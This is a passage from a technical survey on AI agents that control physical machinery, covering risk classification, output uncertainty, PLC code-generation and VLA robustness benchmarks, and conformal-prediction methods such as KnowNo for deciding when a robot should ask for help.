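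The monograph's test of command authority limits this boundary much as human approval did for the Mars rover. The scheduler remains a digital agent if a supervisor decides whether to start each job, but it has authority over the machines if they carry out its job list automatically, even though the list contains no motor commands.

### Which criteria help to judge physical risk

Human mediation is the most useful of these criteria because a person who understands the situation can refuse to carry out a bad instruction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor with one that gives treatment through a connected device. The same model error affects the patient much more directly in the second system.

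However, having a person between the agent and the physical world does not make a system safe. Suppose smart glasses wrongly indicate to a technician that a machine has no power. The technician is supposed to catch the mistake but is also the person it would hurt. Such mistakes are plausible, since Fung and colleagues report that models that handle images and text still invent steps when planning actions. Mediation reduces the risk only if the person has the knowledge, time and authority to disagree.

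Reversibility is just as important, but it is a property of individual actions rather than of agents. *Physical AI* points out that physical systems generally have no exact and easy way to reset, for example after a chemical spills or a component is damaged. Xu proposes that agents treat actions according to their reversibility and potential impact. A low-risk action, such as looking something up, can run with little deliberation, while a high-risk one should trigger further checks or a request for human confirmation. Xu's examples of irreversible actions are all digital ones, namely writing data, deploying software and making payments, so software agents can take irreversible actions as well as physical agents.

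On a production line, a belt that has run too far forward can often be run back, but the damage from a press closing on a misplaced part cannot be undone. One agent may be able to call the functions that control both machines. If the designer classifies only the agent as a whole, both functions get the same level of protection, so it makes more sense to assess each function separately.

Directness of actuation describes how much of the movement the model determines. A VLA outputs the arm's displacements, while the conveyor agent only selects a movement that engineers have programmed. Ren and colleagues note that such commands remain subject to the equipment's control logic and to its interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action unless stated conditions hold. Less direct actuation leaves more places for a check but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

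The harm an agent can do also depends on the force of the machine, not only on how directly the agent controls it. A VLA that moves a small arm among plastic parts acts very directly but may do little harm, whereas a single function call that closes a press could do much more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure of causal impact can in principle account for such differences, but its grades are too broad to replace an examination of the machine.

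The other criteria mostly describe form or purpose. Whether an agent has a face matters for trust, and whether someone wears it matters for privacy. The state it is supposed to change helps researchers decide what to measure. The type of input is even less related to physical risk. In *AI Agents and Agentic AI*, a manufacturing review by a different group, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025) separate agents that rely on text from those that also process images, sound and other data. This puts smart glasses and a VLA-driven arm in the same category, although only the arm has a motor. The review also has a category called "agentic AI" for systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision, which affects how often a person can intervene but not what the system can move.

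### The case for two classes

A scheme with only two classes can be enough for a particular purpose. Dai and colleagues study communication networks, where the requirements change sharply if an agent has a physical carrier. They write that robot control often needs a cycle of 1 millisecond, with timing variations below 1 microsecond. Somebody reading a chatbot's answer would not notice a delay of 10 milliseconds, but if only 1% of a robot's commands arrive that late, the robot may become unstable or endanger the people working with it.

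Two classes are also easier to apply consistently than three, because a third class adds boundaries that people can disagree about. The chatbot and the arm are easy to classify under either two-way scheme. The conveyor agent is harder because it is unclear whether the equipment belongs to the agent. That question has to be settled however many classes there are, so adding a hybrid class would not make the case clearer.

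A survey can also combine a two-way scheme with a second, independent property, as *Industrial Agentic AI* does with capability levels. For physical risk, a better second property would be whether a person must approve an output before it can move anything. A scheduler whose jobs need a supervisor's approval and an agent that starts a conveyor on its own could both still be classified as "software-based", but the second property would show that they need different protection.

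Without such an addition, having only two classes can mislead readers, just as the word "sandbox" can, because they may take "disembodied" to mean harmless. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a disembodied agent can reach the physical world through an intermediary, but their scheme doesn't distinguish between a supervisor who can reject a schedule and a controller that carries out every valid command.

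## Why is an uncertain output a bigger problem when it moves a machine?

A controller that carries out every valid command will also carry out valid commands that are wrong. Output uncertainty means that when a language model chooses the commands, nobody can know in advance whether the next one will be correct or whether a second run would produce the same one. On a machine, correctness matters more than consistency, because a command that is wrong every time does more harm than one that varies between two acceptable forms.

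### Where the uncertainty comes from

Random sampling is the most obvious cause, and an engineer can remove it by setting the temperature to 0, but two runs may still differ. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, point to numerical effects and to dynamic batching, in which a server groups requests and computes them together. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the last digits of a result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A different batch can change the order in which the server adds up numbers inside the model. If two tokens have almost equal scores, such a small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

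Neither cause explains why a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports asking GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. It answered 6, but the digit is 5. The survey classes this as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more training data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted, such as tomorrow's temperature, and no amount of training removes it. A factory has both. A model can learn from a manual what a gripper's signals mean, but not exactly when the next part will arrive. A usable estimate of confidence also can't come from the model's tone. In another of the survey's examples, a model states that it is "100% confident" in a false answer about the lowest temperature in Antarctica.

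An ambiguous instruction can lead to a mistake because the model has to pick one reading, which turns input uncertainty into output uncertainty. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four automation practitioners review the 100 task descriptions in *PLCWorld*, a benchmark of PLC programming tasks, and then revised 18 of them for various reasons. Few requests on a shop floor get that much editing. One of the original descriptions left it unclear whether the job was complete only when the packages had physically arrived and the handling devices had returned. The revised version requires both, and the finished state has to last for half a second.

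Conditions may also differ from those in the model's training data. A VLA trained with the camera in one position may fail after someone moves the camera, even when the instruction is clear and the sampling settings are the same.

### Repeatable output can still be wrong

A language model's output can be repeatable without being reliable, as with the conveyor command that read "forward" on every run. The two are easy to confuse because a well-made conventional machine is both. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write programs for all their tasks three times, and the programs succeeded in 63.42%, 61.10% and 63.42% of the test cases. An engineer cannot tell from these steady averages whether any one program works.

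Variation, on the other hand, is often harmless. Mandl and colleagues define two results as process-equivalent if they agree in every property that later steps use. If $\pi(y)$ stands for those properties of a result $y$, then

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

They have software development in mind, where the relevant properties include tested behaviour and new dependencies. For a conveyor, the relevant properties would be the belt's movement, its timing and the part's final position. Two programs can differ in every line and still match on all three. Kim and colleagues wrote 72 alternative programs for their own tasks, varying the order of preparation or the scheduling, and all of them did the job without a safety violation. An engineer therefore needs to know which differences change what the machine does, and making every run identical would be the wrong goal.

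### What the physical world adds

A database can cancel a half-finished transaction. Other business software defines a compensating step, such as a refund, for an action it may need to undo. Mandl and colleagues write that where no such step exists, the control may have to come before the action. Many physical actions have no such step, and restarting can add to the damage. In an example from *Physical AI*, a laboratory robot has dispensed a dose but the confirmation was lost, so a program that repeats its last command doubles the dose.

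The agent also has to choose its actions from late and incomplete measurements. If a tool is moving at half a metre per second, an image that is 20 milliseconds old shows it one centimetre behind its current position. Depth cameras often return missing or misleading distances for clear glass and shiny metal, and the robot's own hand can hide the point of contact just before contact. Encoders measure how far a joint has turned, but they cannot show whether the object is slipping between the fingers. Adding sensors helps only if they provide independent evidence. *Physical AI* points out that estimates based on the same wrong calibration can agree even when the sample is wrong.

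These limits make it hard to know whether a command has taken effect. For example, a stepper motor turns in small fixed steps, and simple equipment tracks the motor's position by counting the steps it has commanded. If the load is too heavy, the motor misses steps while the count continues, so the count no longer matches the motor's actual position. A chatbot doesn't have this problem because its text is the finished product, but a factory agent can send the right command, receive a confirmation and still have nothing in the gripper. Engineers call it a silent fault when equipment reports success without the physical effect.

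One advantage of the physical world is that a measurement can sometimes show whether the agent got it right. A balance can show whether the powder reached the vial, but no instrument can measure whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound. However, someone has to install the balance, and the agent has to wait for the reading before continuing.

### How small error rates add up

Most jobs take many steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole job. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is $p^n$. For 20 steps at 98%,

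$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

An agent that makes one mistake in fifty steps therefore fails at one job in three.

Checking and recovery change the result. *Physical AI* gives a simple formula in which $d$ is the chance of detecting a failed step and $r$ is the chance that one recovery attempt then succeeds. If all steps are alike, the probability of finishing the job is

$$P = \left[\,p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,\right]^n$$

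With $d = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, the success rate of a single step rises from 98% to 99.44%. All of these figures are illustrative, not measured.

| | Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 98% | 67% | 36% |
| Half as many errors, no checking | 99% | 82% | 61% |
| Original errors, with checking and recovery | 99.44% | 89% | 76% |

With these values, a fairly good way to notice and repair mistakes helps more than halving the number of mistakes. But the formula treats every recovery as complete. A part that the robot dropped and picked up again may have a crack that no sensor detects. Each recovery also takes time, so a production line can finish most of its jobs and still produce very little per hour.

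The assumption that steps fail independently is even weaker. If all the errors come from a camera that is misaligned one day in fifty, every step fails on that day and none fails on the others. Each step still succeeds 98% of the time on average, but the whole job now succeeds 98% of the time too, instead of 67%. Correlation between steps can therefore raise the job's success rate. It also makes retries useless, because on the bad day the robot tries again with the same misaligned camera.

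Correlation between the agent's errors and those of its checks only makes the checks less effective. If a check relies on the same false assumption as the command, $d$ falls to zero and the job is back at 67%. Voting among several models, which Liang and Tong recommend, has the same weakness. If three models each err independently on 2% of commands, at least two are wrong on about 0.12% of commands. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 2%, the same as a single model.

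Showing that an agent has a high success rate also takes many trials. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, since an agent that fails that often has a 5% chance of such a streak.

### PLC programs that compile but put out wrong signals

Most software checks on a PLC program happen before it controls a machine, and the most common is whether it compiles. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* measures how much this check misses. Its benchmark, CycleBench, has 301 mostly small tasks, each with a reference program that the language models never receive. A test system runs the model's program and the reference under identical conditions and compares every output after every scan, and a single wrong value counts as a failure.

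Eight models wrote programs for these tasks, both directly and through adapted versions of three published workflows that add planning and repair. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled but only 72.07% matched the reference throughout. When GPT-5.5 wrote directly, 96.68% compiled and 84.39% matched throughout. Across all eight models writing directly, the share of correct programs fell from 87.17% for tasks whose reference has at most 20 lines to 48.61% for those with more than 80.

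Comparing the programs at every scan catches errors that later disappear, as one failure shows. A shift register holds a row of recent values, here four, and on a signal each value moves one place along. GPT-4o's program put the new value into the first place before copying the first place into the second, the second into the third, and so on, so the new value overwrote the whole row. After four ones, a new zero should have given 0111, but the program gave 0000. Two scans later a reset cleared everything, and the two programs agreed from then on.

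A test that checks only the last scan would have passed this program. Among 157 programs that compiled and ran but behaved wrongly, such a test misses 98. Checking the first scan, the last scan and every fifth scan misses 34 of the 157, though that number ranges from 19 to 44 depending on which scan the count starts from. Whether one wrong scan matters depends on the device. A heavy motor hardly responds to a signal that lasts 10 milliseconds, but a counter may register it, and a latching valve may stay open.

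Better generation methods help somewhat. The study's CycleGen method has the model write tests, then write five candidate programs without access to those tests. It repairs candidates that do not compile and selects one based on its test results. This raised the average success rate from 74.63% to 83.31%. But the tests were often wrong. In a smaller trial, only 75 of 138 usable test sets fully accepted the correct reference program. Because one model writes both the tests and the code, the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

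CycleBench feeds each program a fixed series of inputs, so the program's outputs never affect the next sensor readings. If a program fails to close the gripper, the next input still arrives as planned. The fixed inputs also cannot show when a program fails because the machine carries out commands more slowly than the program allows for.

### A simulated plant that responds at each scan

Kim and colleagues built PLCWorld to include the plant's response. In each scan, the model's program reads the sensors and sets its outputs. A simulated plant then advances by one scan interval, so grippers close a little further and conveyors carry parts a little further along. The plant's new state determines the sensor readings for the next scan.

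Their main example is a gripper that must take hold of a part before a lift raises it. A faulty program might contain lines like these, which simplify the idea:

```
Grip := TRUE;
WaitTimer(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
IF WaitTimer.Q THEN
    Lift := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

In one of the benchmark's easy tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close. A program that closes the gripper, waits 0.15 seconds and then raises the lift works if the gripper closes in 0.12 seconds. If closing takes 0.18 seconds, the lift rises without the part, even though the commands came in the right order and no component is broken. The program can avoid this by raising the lift when a sensor confirms that the gripper holds the part, instead of after a fixed wait.

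Testing the faulty program on one fast gripper would never reveal the mistake. PLCWorld therefore runs each program under several conditions, varying the starting state, the response times or the arrival of requests, for a total of 473 cases across 100 tasks. Half the tasks involve motion control, such as positioning a table, and half involve handling materials. Easy tasks use one basic function, medium tasks link several functions of a single job, and hard tasks require independent jobs to share equipment or space.

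Each case gets separate scores for success and safety. The program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state in time and in a permitted order. It commits a safety violation if it breaks a stated rule at any point, for example by moving a device while an interlock forbids it. A program can finish the job and still break a rule, or fail without breaking one.

Writing directly, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium ones and 24.51% of hard ones. The separate scores for the two halves show how violations rise as success falls:

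| Difficulty | Motion control: success | Motion control: violations | Material handling: success | Material handling: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.33% | 1.67% | 97.83% | 0.00% |
| Medium | 75.58% | 7.05% | 93.06% | 1.77% |
| Hard | 15.97% | 65.12% | 27.87% | 32.24% |

The violation rates count only programs that were able to run. Kim and colleagues caution that the hard tasks differ from the easy ones in more than their shared equipment. A hard motion task averages 128 input and output signals, compared with 9 for an easy one. The fall to 24.51% therefore does not show that coordination is the cause.

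A single score would not show both whether a program does the job and whether it does so safely. Over its three rounds, GPT-5.5 had 16 cases in which the program completed the job but broke a safety rule. On hard material handling, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded about five times as often as Claude Sonnet 5 (22.13% against 4.37%), but its violation rate was slightly higher (54.77% against 53.10%). A model can also have a low violation rate while failing most tasks. GPT-4o had no violations on easy motion tasks but succeeded in only 7.78% of cases.

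Before a program enters the plant, PLCWorld checks that it has the right structure, declares its signals correctly and uses only supported commands. When GPT-5.5's programs passed this check, 37.33% of cases still ended in failure, a safety violation or both. For the other models, the share ranged from 30.68% to 87.67%. In AutoPLC, one of four adapted workflows, a commercial compiler accepted 94 of the 100 programs, but these still went wrong in 179 of 452 cases. None of the workflows did consistently better than GPT-5.5 writing the programs directly.

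When Kim and colleagues gave the programs twice as long to finish, no directly prompted model gained more than 1.34 percentage points, so the programs were not simply too slow.

A program from another workflow, Agents4PLC, shows how a check can contain the same mistake it is supposed to catch. In this workflow, a language model writes properties that the program must satisfy, and a mathematical tool tests the program against them. The program had to release a part onto a waiting receiver. According to the task description, input X22 confirms that the receiver has the part. The program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready, so it waited for X22 before opening the gripper. But X22 could become true only after the gripper had opened, so the gripper held the part through all 1,600 scans under all three conditions.

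The generated properties contained the same misreading, and the program passed. The mathematical tool had no model of the plant and allowed X22 to take any value, so it could not detect that the signal would never arrive. This is the shared error from the compounding calculation, with $d$ equal to zero. A gripper that stays closed breaks no safety rule, but a real line would have stopped.

The method still has some value despite one such program. The workflow verified its properties for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without any violation. The three failures match the three conditions of the X22 task. The tool ran out of time on 69 other tasks. Their programs did much worse, though this may be partly because simpler tasks are quicker to verify.

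The benchmark probably understates failures in some ways and overstates them in others. PLCWorld simulates positions and response times but not contact forces or the bending of parts, so a weak grip never drops a part. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated plants with measurements from physical equipment. Real equipment would probably add failures. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and the tests do not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Each directly prompted model also had only one attempt per program, with no tools and no chance to run the code. An agent that could watch its program fail in simulation and correct it would presumably do better. The results are best read as error rates for unchecked first drafts by models that are no longer the strongest.

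### Robots in changed surroundings

A VLA gives researchers no program to inspect before the robot moves, so they measure how often it completes a task. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, on which models now score close to the maximum. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 98.35%, compared with 96.85% for the well-known model π0.5.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a model can score well on these tests by replaying what it has memorised, because the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. When they removed the bottle that the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before. Two older models, OpenVLA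 and π0, failed every time once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 reached that point at about 0.4.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time by moving the camera, starting the arm in a different pose, rewording the instruction, altering the lighting or the background, blurring the images, or moving or adding objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the resulting test has 10,030 altered tasks, and its standard rule is that models train only on the ordinary demonstrations.

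Later work has improved on the first results, though unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents MCF-Proto, a model that describes movements relative to the current scene rather than to a fixed point in the room. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a "world action model", a type of model related to VLAs, and reports a success rate of 87.8% over all the changes together. The table gives success rates for these two models and for two of those that Fei and colleagues tested.

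| What changed | π0 (2025) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | MCF-Proto (May 2026) | ΔWAM (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Objects moved or added | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

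Without any changes, π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%. Changes in geometry usually lowered success rates more than changes in appearance. In an extreme case, a model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost at most 1.6 percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changed, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

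Some models withstand changes in lighting partly because they have a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. OpenVLA has only the main camera, and changed lighting cut its success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%.

The good scores for changes in wording deserve more suspicion. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. A model that ignores its instructions will score well when they are reworded. In a factory, such a robot would do well as long as every order was for the same part, but it would keep delivering that part after the order changed.

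Factories can avoid some of these problems by bolting the camera down, controlling the lighting and holding each part in a fixture. Under these conditions, the ordinary LIBERO score may be closer to a robot's actual performance than the scores after a change. But these conditions also suit a conventional robot program, which removes much of the reason for using a VLA.

Models that reason before each movement cope much better with a new task. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that handles text and images, in simulation, rewarding each completed task. In every round, the model receives camera images, reasons in text and outputs the gripper's next position. Training raised its success on ordinary LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 80.6% under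 the same procedure. Both scores are well below π0.5's on these familiar tasks.

The order reverses when the robot gets a different task in a familiar scene. π0.5 then succeeds in 0.75% of attempts, according to earlier published results, while the model that Tang and colleagues trained succeeds in 57.4%. Across all the changes they took from LIBERO-PRO, the gap is much smaller, with success rates of 53.3% and 62.1%, because π0.5 does far better on the other kinds of change.

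Tang and colleagues then tested their model on a real two-armed robot, although it had never trained on real equipment. It succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, which involved lining up blocks or lifting an object by 10 centimetres, while the untrained version succeeded in none. That is a notable result, but a production line could not use a robot that fails two times in five. The arm also stops after each movement while the model works out the next one, so the method suits a part lying in a tray better than one on a moving belt.

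## Can an agent tell when its next action is likely to be wrong?

A robot that fails two times in five would be easier to use if it could flag most of the bad attempts in advance. For that it needs calibrated confidence, meaning that when it is 80% confident, it succeeds 80% of the time. Researchers check this by grouping predictions of similar confidence and comparing the confidence in each group with the actual success rate. If an agent is 90% confident in each of 100 grasps and 70 of them succeed, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. The average gap over all groups is the expected calibration error.

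There are two obvious ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model, and neither is reliable. The model can state its own confidence, but it may write "100%" for a false answer. The probability it assigns to each token can also be used, but this measures only how likely the model is to write that token, not whether the token is right. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) report an extreme case in *CoFineLLM*. Before further training, the small open model Gemma3-1B assigned a high probability to a wrong action in every multiple-choice planning problem they gave it.

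A monitor can be well calibrated and still fail to pick out mistakes. In Xia's test, GPT-4o chose the right command in 81 of 100 situations. A monitor that reported 81% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated on that test, but it could not identify the 19 wrong commands. A useful monitor also has to rate failures as riskier than successes. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation.

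### How KnowNo decides when to ask

This line of work began in July 2023 with *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. It introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's raw scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

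The language model first writes four different candidate actions, and software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". A second prompt asks the model to choose a letter from A to E, and the probability it assigns to each letter is used as the probability of that option. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids penalizing longer options, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 90% per token, a ten-token sentence scores 35% and a twenty-token sentence scores 12%.

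An engineer then collects $N$ calibration cases, which are example situations with a known correct option. Each case gets a score:

$$s_i = 1 - p_i(\text{correct option})$$

The score is low if the model favoured the right answer and high if it nearly overlooked it. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and chooses a permitted error rate $\varepsilon$. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the score at rank

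$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$ survives. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

With 400 cases and a permitted error rate of 15%, $401 \times 0.85 = 340.85$, so the cut-off is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.80, options with a probability of at least 0.20 are kept. If the model gives four options 0.62, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and the fifth almost zero, two are kept and the robot asks. If the model gives the best option 0.85, no other option can reach 0.20, so the robot acts.

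If the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or slightly more than 85%. In that case, the correct option has a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$, so the method keeps it.

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gives correct options low probabilities in the calibration cases, so the cut-off lets more options through and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B. The plans were still right in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but the robot had to ask a question in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

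The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and a particular set of 400 may be unusually easy. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cut-off, chosen so that 99% of possible sets would deliver the target rate. For 400 cases, this moves the cut-off from the 341st score to about the 357th. For jobs with several steps, they give each calibration job the score of its worst step. If the correct option is kept at that step, it is kept at every other step too. The target therefore applies to the whole job, which avoids the compounding of small error rates that makes long jobs fail.

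Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots. In one experiment, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them away or threw them out. They compared the method with "Simple Set", which adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a threshold. They adjusted the threshold so that both methods gave the same share of correct plans.

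| Experiment | Method | Correct plan | Completed task | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its targets for correct plans and asked less often than Simple Set. It still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. Many of the instructions were ambiguous by design, so some of these questions were necessary.

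### What the guarantee needs

The ranking argument holds only if new situations resemble the calibration cases. If a factory calibrates its conveyor agent on one product and then introduces another, somebody may have to label new cases because the argument no longer holds. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 cases with single decisions, and four hours to label 400 jobs with several steps.

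The right action also has to be on the list. If it isn't, "an option not listed here" counts as the correct answer and has to pass the cut-off. The person then supplies the missing action, which assumes that they know what to do. Someone who asked for a bowl knows which bowl they meant, but an operator may know no more than the agent about why a part has jammed.

The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded, which is below the 85% target. The guarantee also assumes the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. If the camera software labels a metal bowl as plastic, the model may be very confident in the wrong action.

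A stricter error target needs more data. With 400 cases and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, the cut-off would be the 401st ranked case, which doesn't exist, so no option is ruled out and the robot always asks. A cut-off at that error rate requires at least 999 cases. An error rate of 15% is acceptable in a kitchen experiment but far too high for most production lines.

The 85% is a share of all decisions, including those in which a person supplied the answer, so the robot's unaided decisions can be much worse. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) measured unaided decisions separately in *Introspective Planning*. They ran KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks with an emphasis on safety, and it achieved 84.5% success overall. But when the robot was certain enough to act alone, its choice was wrong or overconfident 35.3% of the time. The second figure matters more for a machine that works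 unattended between questions.

### Fewer needless questions

Liang and colleagues also found that KnowNo asked questions on 51.3% of the unambiguous tasks. An operator who keeps getting such questions may start to answer them without thinking. To address this, Liang and colleagues propose introspective planning, which gives the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity. For each of 400 training tasks, a person marks the valid options and the language model explains why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, software retrieves the three most similar tasks and adds them to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new case before it assigns probabilities, and the rest works as in KnowNo.

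| | KnowNo | Introspective planning with a cut-off | Introspective planning without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Tasks with a question | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Questions about unambiguous tasks | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Errors when certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

In the last column, the model names the options that it considers valid, without conformal prediction. That version does best on three of the four measures but has no guarantee. The cut-off apparently worsens the results of a model that reasons well, because it replaces the model's considered answer with a threshold on letter probabilities. An engineer has to choose between better measured performance and a mathematical guarantee that holds only in familiar conditions. Liang and colleagues warn against relying on their method in safety-critical systems, because it can't distinguish between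 kinds of uncertainty.

CoFineLLM, from November 2025, instead changes the model. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary training takes no account of the cut-off that engineers apply later. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \,\psi \,\max(0,\; p_{\text{rival}} - \delta)$$

The usual term $L_{\text{CE}}$ raises the probability of the correct action. In the penalty, $\delta$ is the minimum probability an action needs to be kept, and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong action. The factor $\psi$ is near 1 when the correct action's probability is well above $\delta$ and near 0 when it is well below. The model therefore learns to include the correct action first and then to exclude the wrong ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and the program recalculates $\delta$ at intervals as the model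 changes.

They tested CoFineLLM with Gemma3-1B in a simulated grid world, where an agent turns, moves, and picks up and drops coloured objects. With a target of 95%, the untrained model needed help at every step because it never ruled out any of the six possible actions. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM to 9.7%. The agent asked no questions in 49.8% of missions with CoFineLLM, compared with 41.2% after ordinary training. In a new grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, the help rate was 6% with CoFineLLM and 11.7% after ordinary training.

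So ordinary training brought most of the improvement, and the penalty removed about a quarter of the remaining questions in familiar surroundings and half in new ones. Wang and colleagues also ran some of the plans on a small wheeled robot with an arm. However, the model received the exact position of every object as text, and a factory camera cannot guarantee exact positions.

### Confidence in a model that outputs movements

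KnowNo needs a short list of options, so it suits an agent that chooses among named functions but not a VLA. OpenVLA expresses movements as tokens, so it at least assigns them probabilities. Other VLAs, including π0.5, refine random noise into a trajectory, which yields no explicit probability. Three studies from 2026 look for a warning signal in different places.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four copies of a model, add small random changes to some of the copies' weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and measure how much the copies disagree. The original and the copies receive the same image and instruction, but only the original controls the robot. The changes should make little difference where the training data determined the right movement well, but the copies should disagree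 where the data left it open.

An alarm sounds if the disagreement, averaged over recent steps, passes a threshold. Lee and Har set the threshold with the ranking method that KnowNo uses. They take the highest disagreement from each of 50 successful runs under familiar conditions and use the second highest of those 50 values, which limits false alarms in such runs to about 5%. This limit does not apply under new conditions, where they could only measure how well the alarm worked.

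They did so with π0.5 in 6,000 simulated attempts in which objects had moved or changed, or the surroundings were different. The average AUROC was 0.866. Comparing several trajectories drawn from the unaltered model gave a lower average, 0.814, probably because such trajectories also differ when there are several good ways to do the task. Results varied widely, from 0.961 in one group of tasks with moved objects to 0.640 in another.

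On a real arm, they trained π0.5 to put a green cup into a box and then gave it a black one. In 50 recorded attempts, 20 of which failed, disagreement detected failures with an AUROC of 0.862. A simpler detector that only measures how unfamiliar the model's internal state is reached 0.948, but in simulation it had ranged from 0.542 to 0.968. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to be a good warning sign when a robot repeats one fixed task, as many factory robots do, but an erratic one across many tasks.

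Lee and Har's method needs adjustment, although they describe it as free of training. The best size for the weight changes was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. On the real arm, a setting of 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. They found the right value using 20 successful and 10 failed attempts with the green cup. A factory that adjusted the method the same way would also need a few failed attempts from its own robot.

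*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to estimate the probability that the current attempt will succeed. It first trains a small network to recognise familiar states. It labels every step of the successful demonstrations with random values of +1 or −1 and trains the network to predict them. The network can memorise the values for a state that occurs once, but for a state that occurs $n$ times, its best prediction of each value is the average of $n$ random values, and the expected square of that average is $1/n$. An output far from zero therefore indicates a rare state.

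The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a problem after the lift. Huang and colleagues then combine the network's outputs over the attempt so far and convert the result into a probability, using a two-parameter curve fitted to labelled successes and failures.

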